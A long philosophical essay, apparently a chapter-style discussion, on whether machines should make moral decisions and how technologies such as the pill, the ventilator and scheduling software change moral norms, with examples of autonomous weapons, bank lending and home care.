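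They don't regard the objection as decisive, because other considerations could outweigh it, for example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do. They also accept the odd consequence that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would be open to an objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary landmine, because only the first kind chooses whom to kill. They add that the first kind would still be an improvement in another respect, since it could spare civilians.

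The most damaging reply is that people often act without the right reasons too. Soldiers fire because they are frightened or following orders, and an official may approve a claim because he wants to go to lunch. Many institutions try to make motives irrelevant. A clerk who despises a claimant must still pay her what the law allows, and once he has paid, she has received everything she was owed. Purves and colleagues could answer that the clerk was at least capable of better motives, but it's hard to see how this benefits the claimant. The first premise seems plausible where the motive is part of what one person owes another, as with forgiveness or comfort, and perhaps with taking a life. It seems weak for most administrative decisions.

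The people who use a machine may also have the right reasons for what it does. Legislators who set pensions by a formula have reasons for the formula, and the program that calculates each payment needs none of its own. This defence is harder to make for an autonomous weapon, because the people who launch it may not know whom it will attack.

The third premise leaves open whether the argument applies to all machines or only to present ones. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that an entity with no conscious experience could still act for moral reasons. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, or want a marker to write on a whiteboard, without the belief or desire feeling like anything. Semler argues that the same holds for the other capacities that moral agency requires, which are possessing moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding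 morality.

Her view doesn't imply that any existing AI system has such concepts. But if she is right, the third premise is true at most of the machines people have built so far, and engineers could one day build one to which the argument doesn't apply. To extend the argument to every possible machine, its defenders would have to show that acting for moral reasons requires something no machine could have.

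### Respect for the person affected

A decision can also wrong the person on the receiving end. This argument has a similar shape, but it starts from what people are owed:

1. Whoever decides whether to kill someone, how to judge them or how to care for them owes that person some recognition of what is at stake for them.
2. Only someone who can grasp what it means to lose one's life, freedom or dignity can give this recognition.
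3. A machine cannot grasp it.
4. Therefore people who hand such a decision to a machine wrong the person it affects, even if the decision is correct.

Weizenbaum came close to this argument when he wrote that a surgeon needs some psychological distance to cut into living flesh but should keep some perception of the patient as a whole person. The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in *Robots and Respect* (2016). He draws on Thomas Nagel's view that even in war, enemies must treat each other as persons. A weapon that matches a shape to a target profile can't see an enemy as a human being with a life to lose, as a soldier who kills him still can.

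But soldiers already kill people without giving them this kind of recognition. An artillery crew shells a position on a map without seeing who is there, and bombing often gives the people below no chance to surrender. Anyone who accepts these practices can't reject autonomous weapons merely because nobody considers each target as an individual. Someone could reject all of them, but that objection applies to much of modern warfare, not just to machines.

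Suppose soldiers attacking a building would kill five civilians, and a more accurate autonomous weapon would kill two. Supporters of the respect argument also need to explain why three more civilians should die so that a human makes the decision.

Sparrow also acknowledged that the argument is strongest if the robot does the killing. If the robot is only a tool that soldiers use to kill, whether using it is disrespectful depends on what people conventionally think respect requires. He still thought the case strong enough to justify a ban. But conventions of respect change. Many people once thought it rude to type a personal letter, and hardly anyone does now.

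If automated targeting became ordinary, it might likewise lose its insulting meaning, and the objection would weaken because social morality had changed. A defender of the objection could reply that people routinely treated with contempt may stop expecting better, but that the contempt is still real. It would be hard to settle this by asking people how they feel, since both sides expect them to feel less insulted over time.

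Judging someone respectfully involves an exchange as well as an attitude. A defendant can speak to the judge, and the judge has to listen and give reasons. Berry quotes Weizenbaum's 1972 warning that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", so people have no basis for challenging it. Legal rights to a human decision, and the debate about responsibility gaps, partly respond to this worry. Yet a defendant who gets four minutes with a tired judge may receive very little recognition, and a system that gave its reasons and let him correct its facts might be more useful to him. Many people dislike the idea of a machine judging them, but that alone doesn't show that being judged by one would be disrespectful.

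Whether it is disrespectful to have a machine care for someone depends a good deal on consent. A woman who would rather have a machine than a stranger help her wash isn't disrespected when she gets one. She may be if the nursing home has dismissed its staff and offers her nothing else. The machine understands equally little in both cases, so its lack of understanding can't explain the difference.

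Like the right-reasons argument, the respect argument would not apply to a future machine that understood what people stand to lose. One variant would still apply to such a machine. Perhaps a defendant is owed judgement by a fellow citizen, who lives under the same law and could one day stand trial under it. However much a machine understood, it could not fill that role unless people also made it a member of their community.

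### Whether machines need moral reasoning

The two previous arguments concern particular decisions. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins challenge the whole project of building artificial moral agents. They argue that such machines would place serious demands on society, so the people who want to build them must offer good reasons, and that none of the reasons offered so far is good enough. They conclude that commercial development should not go further until somebody supplies better ones.

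Supporters of artificial moral agents say they are inevitable, because machines will increasingly work in situations where moral norms apply. But a machine can work in such a situation without making the moral decisions. A robot that carries medicine around a hospital affects patients' health, while a nurse still decides who gets what. Supporters also say that moral machines will prevent harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that preventing harm is a matter of safety, and people can make a machine safe without giving it moral reasoning. For example, a microwave oven switches off when someone opens the door.

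A third reason for building moral machines is public trust. But people rely on machines, while trust in the full sense is an attitude towards people, who can betray it. If the public distrusts driverless cars, the companies and regulators behind them, rather than the cars, may need to earn its trust. A fourth reason is that moral machines could block immoral uses, like a car that won't start if the driver has been drinking. But such a car could trap a woman who has had two glasses of wine and is trying to escape a violent partner.

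Supporters also claim that machines could reason about morality better than people because they don't get tired or angry. This assumes an agreed standard of good moral reasoning, which philosophers don't have. Supporters' last argument is that building these machines teaches people about human morality, but researchers can learn this in a laboratory without selling the machines.

Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan reply in *Making Moral Machines* (2021) that there are strong reasons to keep building artificial moral agents, provided that developers do so responsibly. They want to replace arguments for or against all such agents with a discussion of which kinds are appropriate in which settings. That seems right, and the point about safety shows why. Designers of a care robot that reminds a patient to take her pills must decide how often it does so and whether it tells her daughter if she refuses.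 The safest policy is to nag her and report everything, but this overrides her autonomy and privacy, so designers who treat the choice as a matter of safety have taken a moral position.

The example of the car that won't start can also support either side. It is a good argument against crude moral rules in machines, but a more sensitive machine might have recognised the emergency. An override button would also help the woman, but any drunk driver could use it.

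Disagreement about moral theory is a weaker objection than it looks, because people also have to make moral decisions without an agreed theory. They manage partly by limiting the task, as MedEthEx did with refused treatment. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins do rebut the claim that any machine in a morally sensitive setting needs moral reasoning. Often people can redesign the task, or fence off the area where the machine works, and leave the moral decision to a person. Where they can't, as with the care robot at three in the morning, they can use a machine that takes moral considerations into account, use one that ignores them, or not use a machine at all. None of this depends on what machines are ultimately capable of, so a better reason for building machines that reason morally could change the conclusion.

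### Advice and decision

Most of these objections are easier to answer if the machine only gives advice. A doctor acts for the right reason if she reads MYCIN's recommendation, checks its explanation and prescribes the drug because it will help the patient. She can also recognise what is at stake for the patient. Even Purves and colleagues' objection would not apply if a system only told an officer what it had detected and she then made up her own mind.

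Reserving a decision for a person works only if the person actually makes it. If an officer approves a strike because the software recommended it, she may have no more information about the target than the software has. Moor thought that "the computer says so" should not count as a reason unless somebody had rigorously tested the computer's competence. He imagined a company announcing that a computer had decided on a 20% layoff, when it had only listed the fifth of the staff with the least seniority. The managers had made the decision and were using the computer to hide it.

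The form of the advice also matters. If the software prompts the loan officer to ask about the two missed payments, he has a reason to talk to the applicant. A recommendation to refuse the loan gives him a reason to stop there, and so leaves him with less of the judgement that Weizenbaum wanted people to keep.

Keeping a person in charge can also lead to more deaths. In Moor's example of driverless cars, every human override makes an accident more likely, and reducing the software to an adviser would bring the accidents back. Someone who values human decision for its own sake can still defend it there, but must accept the extra deaths. Human control is much easier to justify in prison sentencing, where people disagree about what a correct decision would be, than in braking.

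Advice and decisions can't be neatly separated in psychotherapy, because the conversation is itself the treatment. Even if a psychiatrist reviewed every transcript and approved every diagnosis, the patient would still have spent the hour talking to a program. If Weizenbaum was right about how that affects patients, the psychiatrist's review would not prevent the effect.

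## The case that automation will change morality, as earlier technologies did

Weizenbaum objected to computer psychotherapy partly because he predicted it would spread a damaging image of human beings. Philosophers who study techno-moral change (changes in a society's moral beliefs or practices that technology helps bring about) take such predictions seriously because technology has changed morality before.

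Danaher and Sætra's *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (2023) covers only changes in social morality and leaves open whether moral truth itself ever changes. It treats technology as one cause of these changes, alongside ideologies, institutions and material conditions.

In *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, Swierstra (2013) explains how technology can begin to change morality. Following the philosopher John Dewey, he holds that morality consists mostly of routines that people follow without noticing, which he calls "cold" morality. Someone who has to deliberate before deciding not to kill an annoying colleague, for example, has already gone wrong. A new technology can unsettle one of these routines, for instance by letting people break a rule without the usual consequences. People then have to argue about the rule, and cold morality becomes "hot" ethics. If they reach an answer that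 people accept, it becomes a new routine.

In *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (2022), Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel think this leaves out what makes some changes so disruptive. Routines can change quietly, as when someone moves from the country to the city and gets used to how things are done there. A technology can also cause an uproar before anyone has used it. They think disruption comes from moral uncertainty, when people no longer know which values apply to their situation, or how, and find this distressing. They call the shared search for an answer moral inquiry. When carmakers used software to evade emissions tests, the public was outraged but not uncertain, so Nickel and colleagues don't count the case as moral disruption.

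### The pill and sexual morality

Swierstra writes that before the contraceptive pill, Dutch morality confined sex to marriage and reproduction, guarded women's sexuality more closely than men's, and considered marital rape logically and legally impossible. The risk of unwanted pregnancy was a powerful deterrent to breaking these rules. Danaher and Sætra cite estimates that effective contraception cut the yearly risk of pregnancy from more than 85% to less than 5%.

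The United States Food and Drug Administration approved the first contraceptive pill in 1960. Nickel and colleagues found a good deal of confusion in the records of the time, and the pill raised different questions for different groups. Students and staff at a Californian university were unsure whether the campus health service should provide contraceptives. Some doctors argued that the pill was not a medical treatment, because people took it for social reasons. Many Catholics softened their views during the 1960s, while most of the Church's authorities did not. Black American women had historical reasons to distrust birth control programmes, but some also had to resist black nationalist leaders who wanted them to have more children.

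In time, a new routine replaced much of the uncertainty. Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, cite surveys in which the share of Americans who called premarital sex "not wrong at all" rose from 29% in the early 1970s to 55% in the 2010s. They add that once people had separated sex from reproduction, one common argument against homosexuality lost its basis.

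The new norm also had an effect few people had foreseen. Danaher and Sætra report Marina Adshade's argument that some people who adopted it used no contraception, or contraception that failed, and that the resulting births reduced the stigma of having a child outside marriage. Failed contraception alone can't explain much of this. If the yearly risk fell from 85% to 5%, pregnancies outside marriage would have become rarer unless about seventeen times as many unmarried people were having sex. The argument therefore holds only if many people took up the new norm without using the pill. A norm about automated decisions could likewise spread to people who don't automate theirs. Once people are used to banks whose software refuses them without giving reasons, a landlord who reads every application himself may stop giving reasons too.

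The pill was not the only cause. Historians also describe a sexual revolution in the 1920s, and Hopster and colleagues list growing individualism and women's paid work among the other explanations for the later one. Moral change also helped to produce the pill. Margaret Sanger, who campaigned for birth control, and the philanthropist Katherine McCormick helped to fund the research in the 1950s because they wanted women to control their own fertility. Hopster and colleagues call contraception an enabling technology, without which the change would have been difficult to bring about, and the evidence seems to support little more than that.

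### The ventilator and the definition of death

The mechanical ventilator, developed in the early 1950s, can keep a patient's heart beating by pumping air into the lungs when the patient can't breathe. Some patients on ventilators had a heartbeat but showed no electrical activity in the brain on an electroencephalogram, and doctors did not know what they owed to a body in that condition. The neurologist C. Miller Fisher, describing comatose patients in 1955, said that doctors had no language for them.

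In 1957, anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII for guidance. He answered that it was up to doctors, especially anaesthetists, to define death. One American newspaper concluded that doctors had the right to do everything possible to keep a patient alive, while another concluded that they were allowed to withdraw artificial means of reviving him.

Transplant surgery made the question more pressing, because surgeons could take organs from a patient on a ventilator only if the patient was dead. They had transplanted a kidney successfully in 1954 and would transplant a heart in 1967. At a symposium in 1966, specialists disagreed about whether to redefine death, and some warned against doing so only to obtain organs. In 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School published criteria for what became known as brain death. Doctors soon accepted the criteria fairly widely, although critics have called them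 philosophically shallow and too influenced by the demand for organs.

The rule that a donor must be dead before surgeons remove his organs did not change. But doctors now counted some patients as dead whom they would previously have counted as alive, so the same rule permitted removals it had once forbidden. Philosophers call "dead" a thick concept, one that describes a condition and also has implications for how to treat someone in it. According to Nickel and colleagues, the doctors were struggling to classify the patients in front of them rather than choosing between moral theories, and a new concept settled much of the moral question.

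Technology can therefore affect a norm by way of moral concepts, which matters for measuring the effects of automation. Suppose a bank has a rule that a person must review every refusal. "Review" means reconsidering the case when officers read whole files, but it may come to mean looking at a number for five seconds and clicking a box once software scores them. A survey on whether a person should review refusals might show the same support before and after, and so miss the change. Brennan and colleagues hold that norms are made of shared attitudes, so on their view the norm would seem to have survived. Researchers would have to ask people what they think a review consists of.

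### Six mechanisms at the bank

Danaher and Sætra identify six mechanisms by which technology changes morality. Two concern decisions, three concern relationships and one concerns perception. They don't claim that the list is complete. They don't discuss lending, so the bank examples here only illustrate how a mechanism might work in that setting. The other examples are theirs unless another author is named.

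New technologies usually add options, and new options bring new duties. Someone away from a wired telephone couldn't be reached, but someone who doesn't answer a mobile phone may have to explain why. Swierstra calls this "can sometimes implies ought". Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, but a duty may arise once technology makes the thing possible. He describes a Dutch court case from 1996 in which the parents of a severely disabled child sued a hospital. Before prenatal tests existed, they could have blamed only fate, but here a gynaecologist had thought it unnecessary to test the foetus, despite the family's history of serious hereditary disease.

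Suppose the bank's software could show each refused applicant which change would have got her the loan. No officer had time to work this out for everyone, and nobody expected him to. Once software can do it in a second, an applicant may feel wronged if the bank keeps the answer to itself. Technology can also move options from one person to another. Danaher and Sætra note that a lock that stops a drunk driver from starting his car takes an option from him at that moment, but gives one to whoever decides to install it. The loan officer's discretion passed to his manager in the same way.

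Technology also changes how much effort, embarrassment and money are involved in doing right or wrong. Anonymous online comments have made it easier to be rude without embarrassment. Phone cameras have made it riskier for a girl from a strict religious community to break its rules among friends, because somebody might film her. Refusing an applicant is harder for a loan officer when he has to do it to her face. An automatic letter spares him that, and experiments on delegation test whether such distance changes how people behave. Automation also makes it easier to ask for a loan, since a man too ashamed of his debts to discuss them with an officer he knows socially may be willing to type them into a form.

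The first relational mechanism is that technology gives people new partners to deal with. Transport and telephones brought people into contact with distant strangers, and they had to work out what they owed them. Robots and AI systems raise the further question of what people owe to something that may have no interests. Sætra argues that love between a person and a robot would be deficient, because it would rest on power, convenience and control instead of mutual respect. On a smaller scale, an applicant dealing with the bank's chatbot might feel that rounding up her income isn't really lying because there is nobody there to deceive, though it misleads the bank just as much as telling a human employee would.

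New technology changes what people expect of each other within existing relationships. Email made it possible to answer a colleague at any hour, so people began to resent colleagues who didn't, and some countries have passed laws against out-of-hours messages from employers. If a bank's software answers most applicants in a minute, a loan officer who takes a week to hear someone out may start to seem inconsiderate, though taking a week used to be a sign of care. It's harder to say whether the software would give loan officers more time for difficult cases. Historians disagree over whether washing machines freed women for paid work or just led families to expect cleaner clothes, and a bank may likewise fill the time its officers save with more files.

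Technology can shift power in either direction. The sociologist Stephen Barley found that American car salesmen used to mislead and hurry customers who had no easy way to compare prices. When customers could look up prices online and end a negotiation by hanging up the phone, the salesmen became more honest. A website that compares lenders might give borrowers more power in the same way. But lenders who learn from their data how desperate each borrower is would gain power over borrowers. Danaher and Sætra also point out that public bodies often rely on software that private companies own, which gives the companies power over the state.

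Lastly, technology can change morality by changing how people perceive things. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that ultrasound changed how expecting parents saw a foetus, because it showed them both a separate being and a possible patient whose defects doctors might detect. Their conclusions depended partly on their existing beliefs, so those who thought the foetus was a child saw a child, while others might see a medical condition they had to make a decision about.

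Sætra suggests that people who work a lot with robots may begin to see humans as robot-like, a habit he calls robotomorphy. They may then regard departures from machine-like rationality as mistakes and become more willing to let algorithms steer people. Weizenbaum feared something similar. A loan officer who reads scores all day might come to think of the woman with the van as a score of 540. But numbers can also help people discover wrongs. An auditor who compares thousands of automated refusals may find that the bank has been turning down applicants from one district for years, a pattern no single officer could have seen.

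### Pistols, ploughs and the lack of a common pattern

Researchers can also start from a large moral change and look for technology's part in it. Hopster and colleagues did this for four cases, including the pill and the end of duelling in Britain. In the seventeenth century, aristocrats duelled with swords, which took years of training. Pistols gradually replaced swords during the eighteenth century. They needed less skill and were easier for people outside the aristocracy to get, so merchants and tradesmen could duel too. Hopster and colleagues suggest that duelling then lost its value as a mark of high rank, and that this helped to end the practice by the middle of the nineteenth century.

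They don't attribute this to greater danger. Early pistols were so inaccurate that duels became less deadly, and fetching them gave tempers time to cool. But the historian Robert Shoemaker, who supplied much of the evidence, rejects the class explanation. In his London records, the share of duellists from outside the gentry grew, but gentlemen remained the vast majority. He thinks duelling declined because people came to admire gentler men, and because the courts and newspapers offered other ways to defend a reputation.

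The plough supplies better evidence. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than farming with hoes and is harder to combine with looking after children, so in societies that adopted it men did most of the farming while women did more of the domestic work. Economists have found that the descendants of these societies still have less equal gender norms than the descendants of societies that used hoes, and fewer women in paid work, in parliament and among the owners of firms. The difference is small, but it remains after the economists allow for income, religion, inheritance rules and many other factors. But the comparison shows only that the societies diverged, because nobody knows what their norms were before the plough arrived.

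In the fourth case, attitudes to farm animals are still changing. Vaccines and antibiotics made factory farming possible, and hidden cameras have since turned many people against it. Meat production has risen at the same time as concern for animals.

Hopster and colleagues conclude that these moral revolutions have no uniform structure, but they find five roles that technology can play. It can change what people are able to do and what they stand to lose by doing it. It can unsettle an established norm, or create an environment (a "niche") in which a particular norm is likely to survive. It can also be a tool for people fighting to change morality or to keep it as it is.

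The idea of a niche adds to Danaher and Sætra's list by explaining how a technology's effects can outlast the technology. If landlords, insurers and employers all began to rely on the bank's scores, schools might teach children to protect their scores, and people might come to see a low one as a sign of bad character. These habits would reinforce one another, and might continue even after the bank had replaced its software with something quite different.

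### Forecasts about equality and medicine

In *Generative AI and the Future of Equality Norms* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2024), Danaher uses the approach to forecast the effects of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. He starts from the claim that people's cognitive ability, both real and perceived, helps determine how well they do in a modern information economy. Early, tentative evidence suggested to him that generative AI has an "inverse skills bias", meaning that it helps less able people more. It might therefore narrow differences in ability and so disrupt norms of equality of opportunity, changing both how societies pursue such equality and what they think it is for.

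Equality of opportunity is, roughly, the norm that people's prospects should depend on their talent and effort rather than on their background. Suppose two job applicants used to write letters of very different quality and now both write good ones with the same software. An employer can no longer tell from the letters who writes better, and the school that spent years teaching one of them to write has to justify those lessons. People might look for some other ability to reward, or ask why ability should determine who gets the job at all. Danaher thinks that in the long run generative AI might give equality norms a new focus or make people care less about equality.

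The first step of the forecast is already in doubt. Economists long held that the computers of the 1990s widened the earnings gap between college and high-school graduates, so a technology that helps the less skilled would reverse that pattern. Experiments that give junior and senior workers the same task find that the juniors gain more from AI. In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, the economist Lichtinger explains that these results may mislead because junior and senior workers often do different tasks. In a law firm, a first-year associate drafts memos while a partner manages clients and plans strategy, and AI can take over the memos more easily. In 2026, Lichtinger and a colleague found suggestive evidence that predicted productivity gains are larger in occupations that demand more expertise.

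Perceived ability may not level out either. Dupree and Liang (2026), in *Unequal causes and consequences of AI use*, propose that people from marginalised groups may turn to AI because they expect others to judge them harshly, and that colleagues who suspect them of using it may then think less of their ability and sincerity. They present this cycle as a hypothesis. If it is right, employers who read a well-written letter would think more highly of an applicant they already thought clever, but would be suspicious of one they didn't.

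Even if AI made people's abilities more equal, the moral consequence would be uncertain. People might conclude that large differences in pay are no longer deserved, or that anyone with such a capable assistant has no excuse for failing. Danaher and Sætra's first mechanism supports the second conclusion as well as the first, since new options tend to remove old excuses.

The home pregnancy test is a precedent from medicine. Nickel and colleagues describe how, before the late 1970s, a woman who wanted medical confirmation of pregnancy had to go to a doctor. With the new kits she could find out alone at home, and many women decided what to do before telling anyone. Some professionals were alarmed, and a 1976 letter in the *American Journal of Public Health* called for legislation to limit the use of such "potentially dangerous" kits. The worry had some basis, because the first kits were complicated.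 But many women still went to a doctor afterwards. The doctor's position changed most, because he was no longer the first to know. Buying a kit also carried a stigma, so some women travelled to another town to do it. The stigma faded as the movement for reproductive rights gained ground.

AI agents that read a patient's test results, follow her symptoms and arrange her appointments could extend this to much of medicine. She might arrive with a diagnosis and expect the physician to check it rather than provide it. Physicians might then owe patients less information and more help in judging it. By Swierstra's principle, patients might also acquire duties. If a man declines to have an agent monitor his blood pressure and then has a stroke, others may hold him partly responsible. The pregnancy test gives some support to the prediction that authority will shift towards the patient, but it is poor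 evidence that this will happen with cancer, where a mistake does far more harm and the patient can't check the answer by waiting a few weeks.

### What the framework can predict

Most of the explanations in this literature are for moral changes that were already known to have happened. For example, people knew that sexual morality had changed before anyone tried to measure how much the pill contributed. Nobody has compiled a matching list of technologies that didn't change morality. Hopster and colleagues chose cases in which technology seemed at first sight to play a part, and Nickel and colleagues chose theirs partly because other scholars had already discussed them. Cases chosen this way can show that technology sometimes changes morality, and by what steps, but not how often. The plough study is an exception, because it compares societies that used the technology with societies that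 didn't.

The mechanisms can also lead to opposite results. Swierstra describes a capsule of artificial blood that lets a bride appear to be a virgin on her wedding night. It lets her escape the norm of virginity but also confirms it, since she and everyone else continue to act as though virginity mattered. The contraceptive pill gave many women more control over their lives, but in a patriarchal marriage it could deprive a wife of one of her few reasons to refuse sex. Killing from thousands of miles away may dull a drone operator's conscience, but he may also have watched his target for so long that he feels he knows him. Neither outcome can refute an account that fits both. Danaher and Sætra concede that moral effects are hard to predict. They offer their list as a guide for designers and researchers and don't argue that any one mechanism matters most.

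The framework is more useful for predicting which questions will arise and who will face them first. In the cases that Nickel and colleagues studied, users and prospective users were the first to be uncertain, while people less directly involved mostly took political positions. Professionals worried about who had the authority to decide. The uncertainty appeared in the record well after each technology was introduced, sometimes several years later, and ended before the public controversy did. Someone studying automated lending could reasonably begin by interviewing loan officers and allow several years before concluding that nothing had changed.

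A single mechanism can also yield a testable prediction. If loan officers refuse fewer people partly because they have to face them, officers who stop meeting applicants should refuse more of the borderline ones. A bank could test this by ending the meetings in a randomly chosen half of its branches and changing nothing else. If refusals didn't rise, the mechanism would not apply in this case, or its effect would be too small to matter. A rise would not necessarily be bad, because some borderline borrowers are better off without the loan.

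Larger predictions are much less certain. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, it is hard to make well-grounded, falsifiable claims about the future except about very broad trends and narrow, quantifiable matters, and futurists seldom hold themselves to their past predictions. Waiting for better evidence has a drawback too. In Pondering AI's *Technical Morality with John Danaher*, Danaher describes an "anticipatory gap", in which a new technology becomes harder to regulate as people come to understand its effects. For example, by the time the effects of automated lending are clear, banks may already have dismissed their loan officers.

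The effects of automation on morality may also be harder to notice than those of earlier technologies. A woman considering the pill had to decide whether to take it, and a doctor with a comatose patient on a ventilator had to decide what to do. Their doubts led to letters, conferences and eventually new norms. When a bank's software refuses a loan applicant, she hasn't chosen to use the software, and the loan officer who might have felt uneasy about refusing her no longer sees her file. If nobody has to ask whether such a decision is right, a norm could weaken without the open argument that accompanied the earlier changes. Researchers who wait for a public controversy before measuring moral beliefs will then have no record of what people believed beforehand.

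## The case that efficiency displaces moral concerns

Critics of efficiency argue that a moral norm could weaken without anyone openly arguing against it. They say speed, cost and measurable output can displace moral considerations in decisions simply because acting on those considerations becomes harder and fewer people have the job of doing so.

A hypothetical agency sends carers to visit old people at home each morning, to wash and dress them, make breakfast and check that they take their tablets. A coordinator plans the visits by hand, and because she knows most of the clients, she leaves extra time for a man who panics when anyone hurries him. Then the agency buys software that schedules visits to minimise the minutes spent on each client.

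### Weber and Ellul on efficient means

The German sociologist Max Weber would have expected the agency to do something like this. In *Bureaucracy* (1922), a chapter of his posthumous *Economy and Society*, he argues that bureaucracy spread because it was technically superior to other forms of administration, much as machines are to production by hand. It was faster, more precise and often cheaper than leaving public business to local notables who did it in their spare time.

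Weber's bureaucracy is a model that real offices only partly match. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) describes its officials as a professional, disciplined, rule-bound and hierarchical body. These officials decide by calculable rules and "without regard for persons", a phrase Weber also applied to the market. He wrote that bureaucracy develops more perfectly the more it is "dehumanized", meaning that officials keep love, hatred and other incalculable feelings out of their work. He didn't mean this only as a complaint. The lords these officials replaced had acted from sympathy, favour and gratitude, which did little for people they disliked.

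Elsewhere in *Economy and Society*, Weber distinguishes formal from substantive rationality. Economic activity is formally rational to the extent that people can and do calculate it in numbers. It is substantively rational to the extent that its results serve some ultimate value, such as equality. The agency's new schedule is more formally rational than the coordinator's because a manager can see what each visit costs. Whether it is more substantively rational depends on how well the clients live and on what the person judging it thinks a good old age involves.

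Weber expected these two kinds of rationality to clash. In his account, impersonal administration by rules satisfies people's moral demand for equality before the law but frustrates their demand for justice in particular cases. He thought formal equality did especially little for people without property, who wanted officials to even out their chances in life.

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and historian of law, extended the argument far beyond offices in *The Technological Society* (published in French in 1954). He used "technique" to mean all the methods people have rationally worked out for the greatest efficiency, in every field of human activity. A way of organising carers or training athletes counts as technique as much as an engine does. Ellul thought that once people can compare methods by their measured results, they no longer really choose between them, because they automatically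 adopt the most efficient one. At the agency, a manager can point to the figures to support shorter visits, so a coordinator who wants longer ones has to justify them.

But efficiency depends on what counts as output, and somebody has to decide that before anyone can compare methods. A short care visit is more efficient than a long one if the visit is only for washing, dressing, breakfast and tablets. If it is also for company, the short visit may just provide less. The argument therefore also needs an explanation of how people settle on one output and stop considering the others.

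### How a number takes over

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits, which count steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily goal. Nguyen doubts that they ever consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

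Value capture, as Nguyen defines it, starts with someone whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. They enter a setting that offers an explicit and usually simplified version of those values, often a number. That version, unmodified, then comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life. In a 2026 interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen says that the simplified version can come from a technology as well as an institution.

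Nguyen doesn't object to every use of a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. A man who wants to feel better in his body may count steps for a few months and stop if he finds he doesn't feel better. He is still judging the step count by his richer aim. In what Nguyen calls application capture, people describe their values as they always did but apply them according to a metric. An academic may sincerely say she cares about truth and still judge each of her articles by its citations.

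Nguyen's main example is the *U.S. News & World Report* ranking of American law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Before the rankings, some schools trained corporate lawyers and others served poor local communities, and applicants had to think about what they wanted. Afterwards, a school that kept to a mission the ranking formula didn't count would drop in the rankings and lose donations and applicants, and most schools gave in to this pressure. Nguyen points out that the administrators may have done so without changing their values, whereas most applicants seemed to care about the ranking itself. Ending the pressure might therefore free the administrators without changing what applicants want.

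People can also come to care about a measure without being pressured to. The committee behind the United Nations index that ranks countries by quality of life warned loudly that the ranking was a gross simplification. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whose work Nguyen cites, governments still became intensely concerned with their position, even though no concrete reward depended on it.

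### The mechanism at the care agency

These ideas, together with two more about algorithms and moral skill, fit into a single mechanism:

1. Managers choose a proxy for a goal.
2. They tune the system to the proxy.
3. Exceptions become costly.
4. Staff lose the discretion to judge cases, and later the practice of judging them.
5. The proxy comes to define good performance.

A home care agency aims to help old people live safely and decently at home. Its manager can't enter that goal into scheduling software, so she enters minutes per client, on condition that carers complete every task on each client's list. This proxy is reasonable at first, because carers who finish promptly can see more people and some visits were running long for no good reason.

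On the old plan, a carer with a six-hour shift saw eight clients for 35 minutes each, with ten minutes of travel per visit. The listed tasks take 26 minutes, so the software cuts each visit to that length, and the carer can see ten clients in the same shift. Across 20 carers, the agency gains 40 visits every morning.

The nine minutes that the software removed had no assigned task, but they let carers cope with surprises. Suppose a carer stays 20 minutes longer than planned on her second visit because the client's husband has just died. On the old plan, she could have shortened the next few visits and been on time for her sixth. On the new plan, all eight remaining clients have to wait an extra 20 minutes, and the software records eight late arrivals. No rule forbids her to stay, but because staying now delays eight other people, she might reasonably conclude that it would be wrong.

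Before the software arrived, she could have phoned the coordinator, who would have moved a visit or sent someone else. The coordinator still has her job, but now supervises a schedule she didn't make. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) examines arrangements like this. Following the sociologist A. Aneesh, he distinguishes three systems by what structures and constrains people's actions: prices in a market, laws and regulations in a bureaucracy, and algorithms in an algocracy. He uses the word "algocracy" neutrally and doesn't mean that computers have seized power.

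Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse in which an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so very different products lie side by side. This wastes less space and time than grouping similar products. The workers understand the system's purpose, but they can't find anything unless the algorithm plots their route. Similarly, the coordinator may have permission to change any of the 200 visits, but she can't tell how changing one will affect the rest, so after a few bad mornings she stops making changes.

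Danaher himself argues that public decisions are politically legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algocratic systems leaves less scope for both. He thinks people subject to coercive authority should be able to examine the factors a system uses, rather than just know roughly what it is for. A private agency doesn't exercise that kind of authority when it sets a rota, but the argument would apply if a council used similar software to decide how much care each resident could have.

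When staff stop judging cases, they may also get worse at it. Green's *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling* defines moral deskilling as the loss of skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice, and credits the idea to the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who developed it in 2015. The idea depends on the view that people acquire virtue as they acquire a skill, by repeating particular practices under the right conditions. A carer, for example, learns to recognise when "I'm fine" isn't true by hearing it from many clients, sometimes wrongly believing it, and having time to discover the mistake. Vallor's earlier paper on care robots, *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011), argued that philosophers were neglecting the moral value of caregiving for caregivers themselves.

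The loss may be greater for people who start work after the change. The old coordinator could probably still plan a humane rota if the software failed, but her successor may never have planned one. Charles Ess calls this "no-skilling", the disappearance of opportunities and environments in which people would have acquired a skill. Vallor doesn't think this outcome is inevitable, since technology could also help people build moral skills, but she doubts that markets and culture currently push it in that direction.

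At the end of the year, the manager ranks the carers. She believes in compassionate care, but she saw none of the visits, so she relies on the record of late arrivals, which is complete and easy to defend to the carers, the owners and the council. The carer who sat with the widow finishes near the bottom, and new recruits learn that good carers are the ones who arrive on time. The manager's values have undergone application capture. The carers' norm of staying with someone in distress may also fade in the way Bicchieri describes, as each carer sees fewer colleagues follow it.

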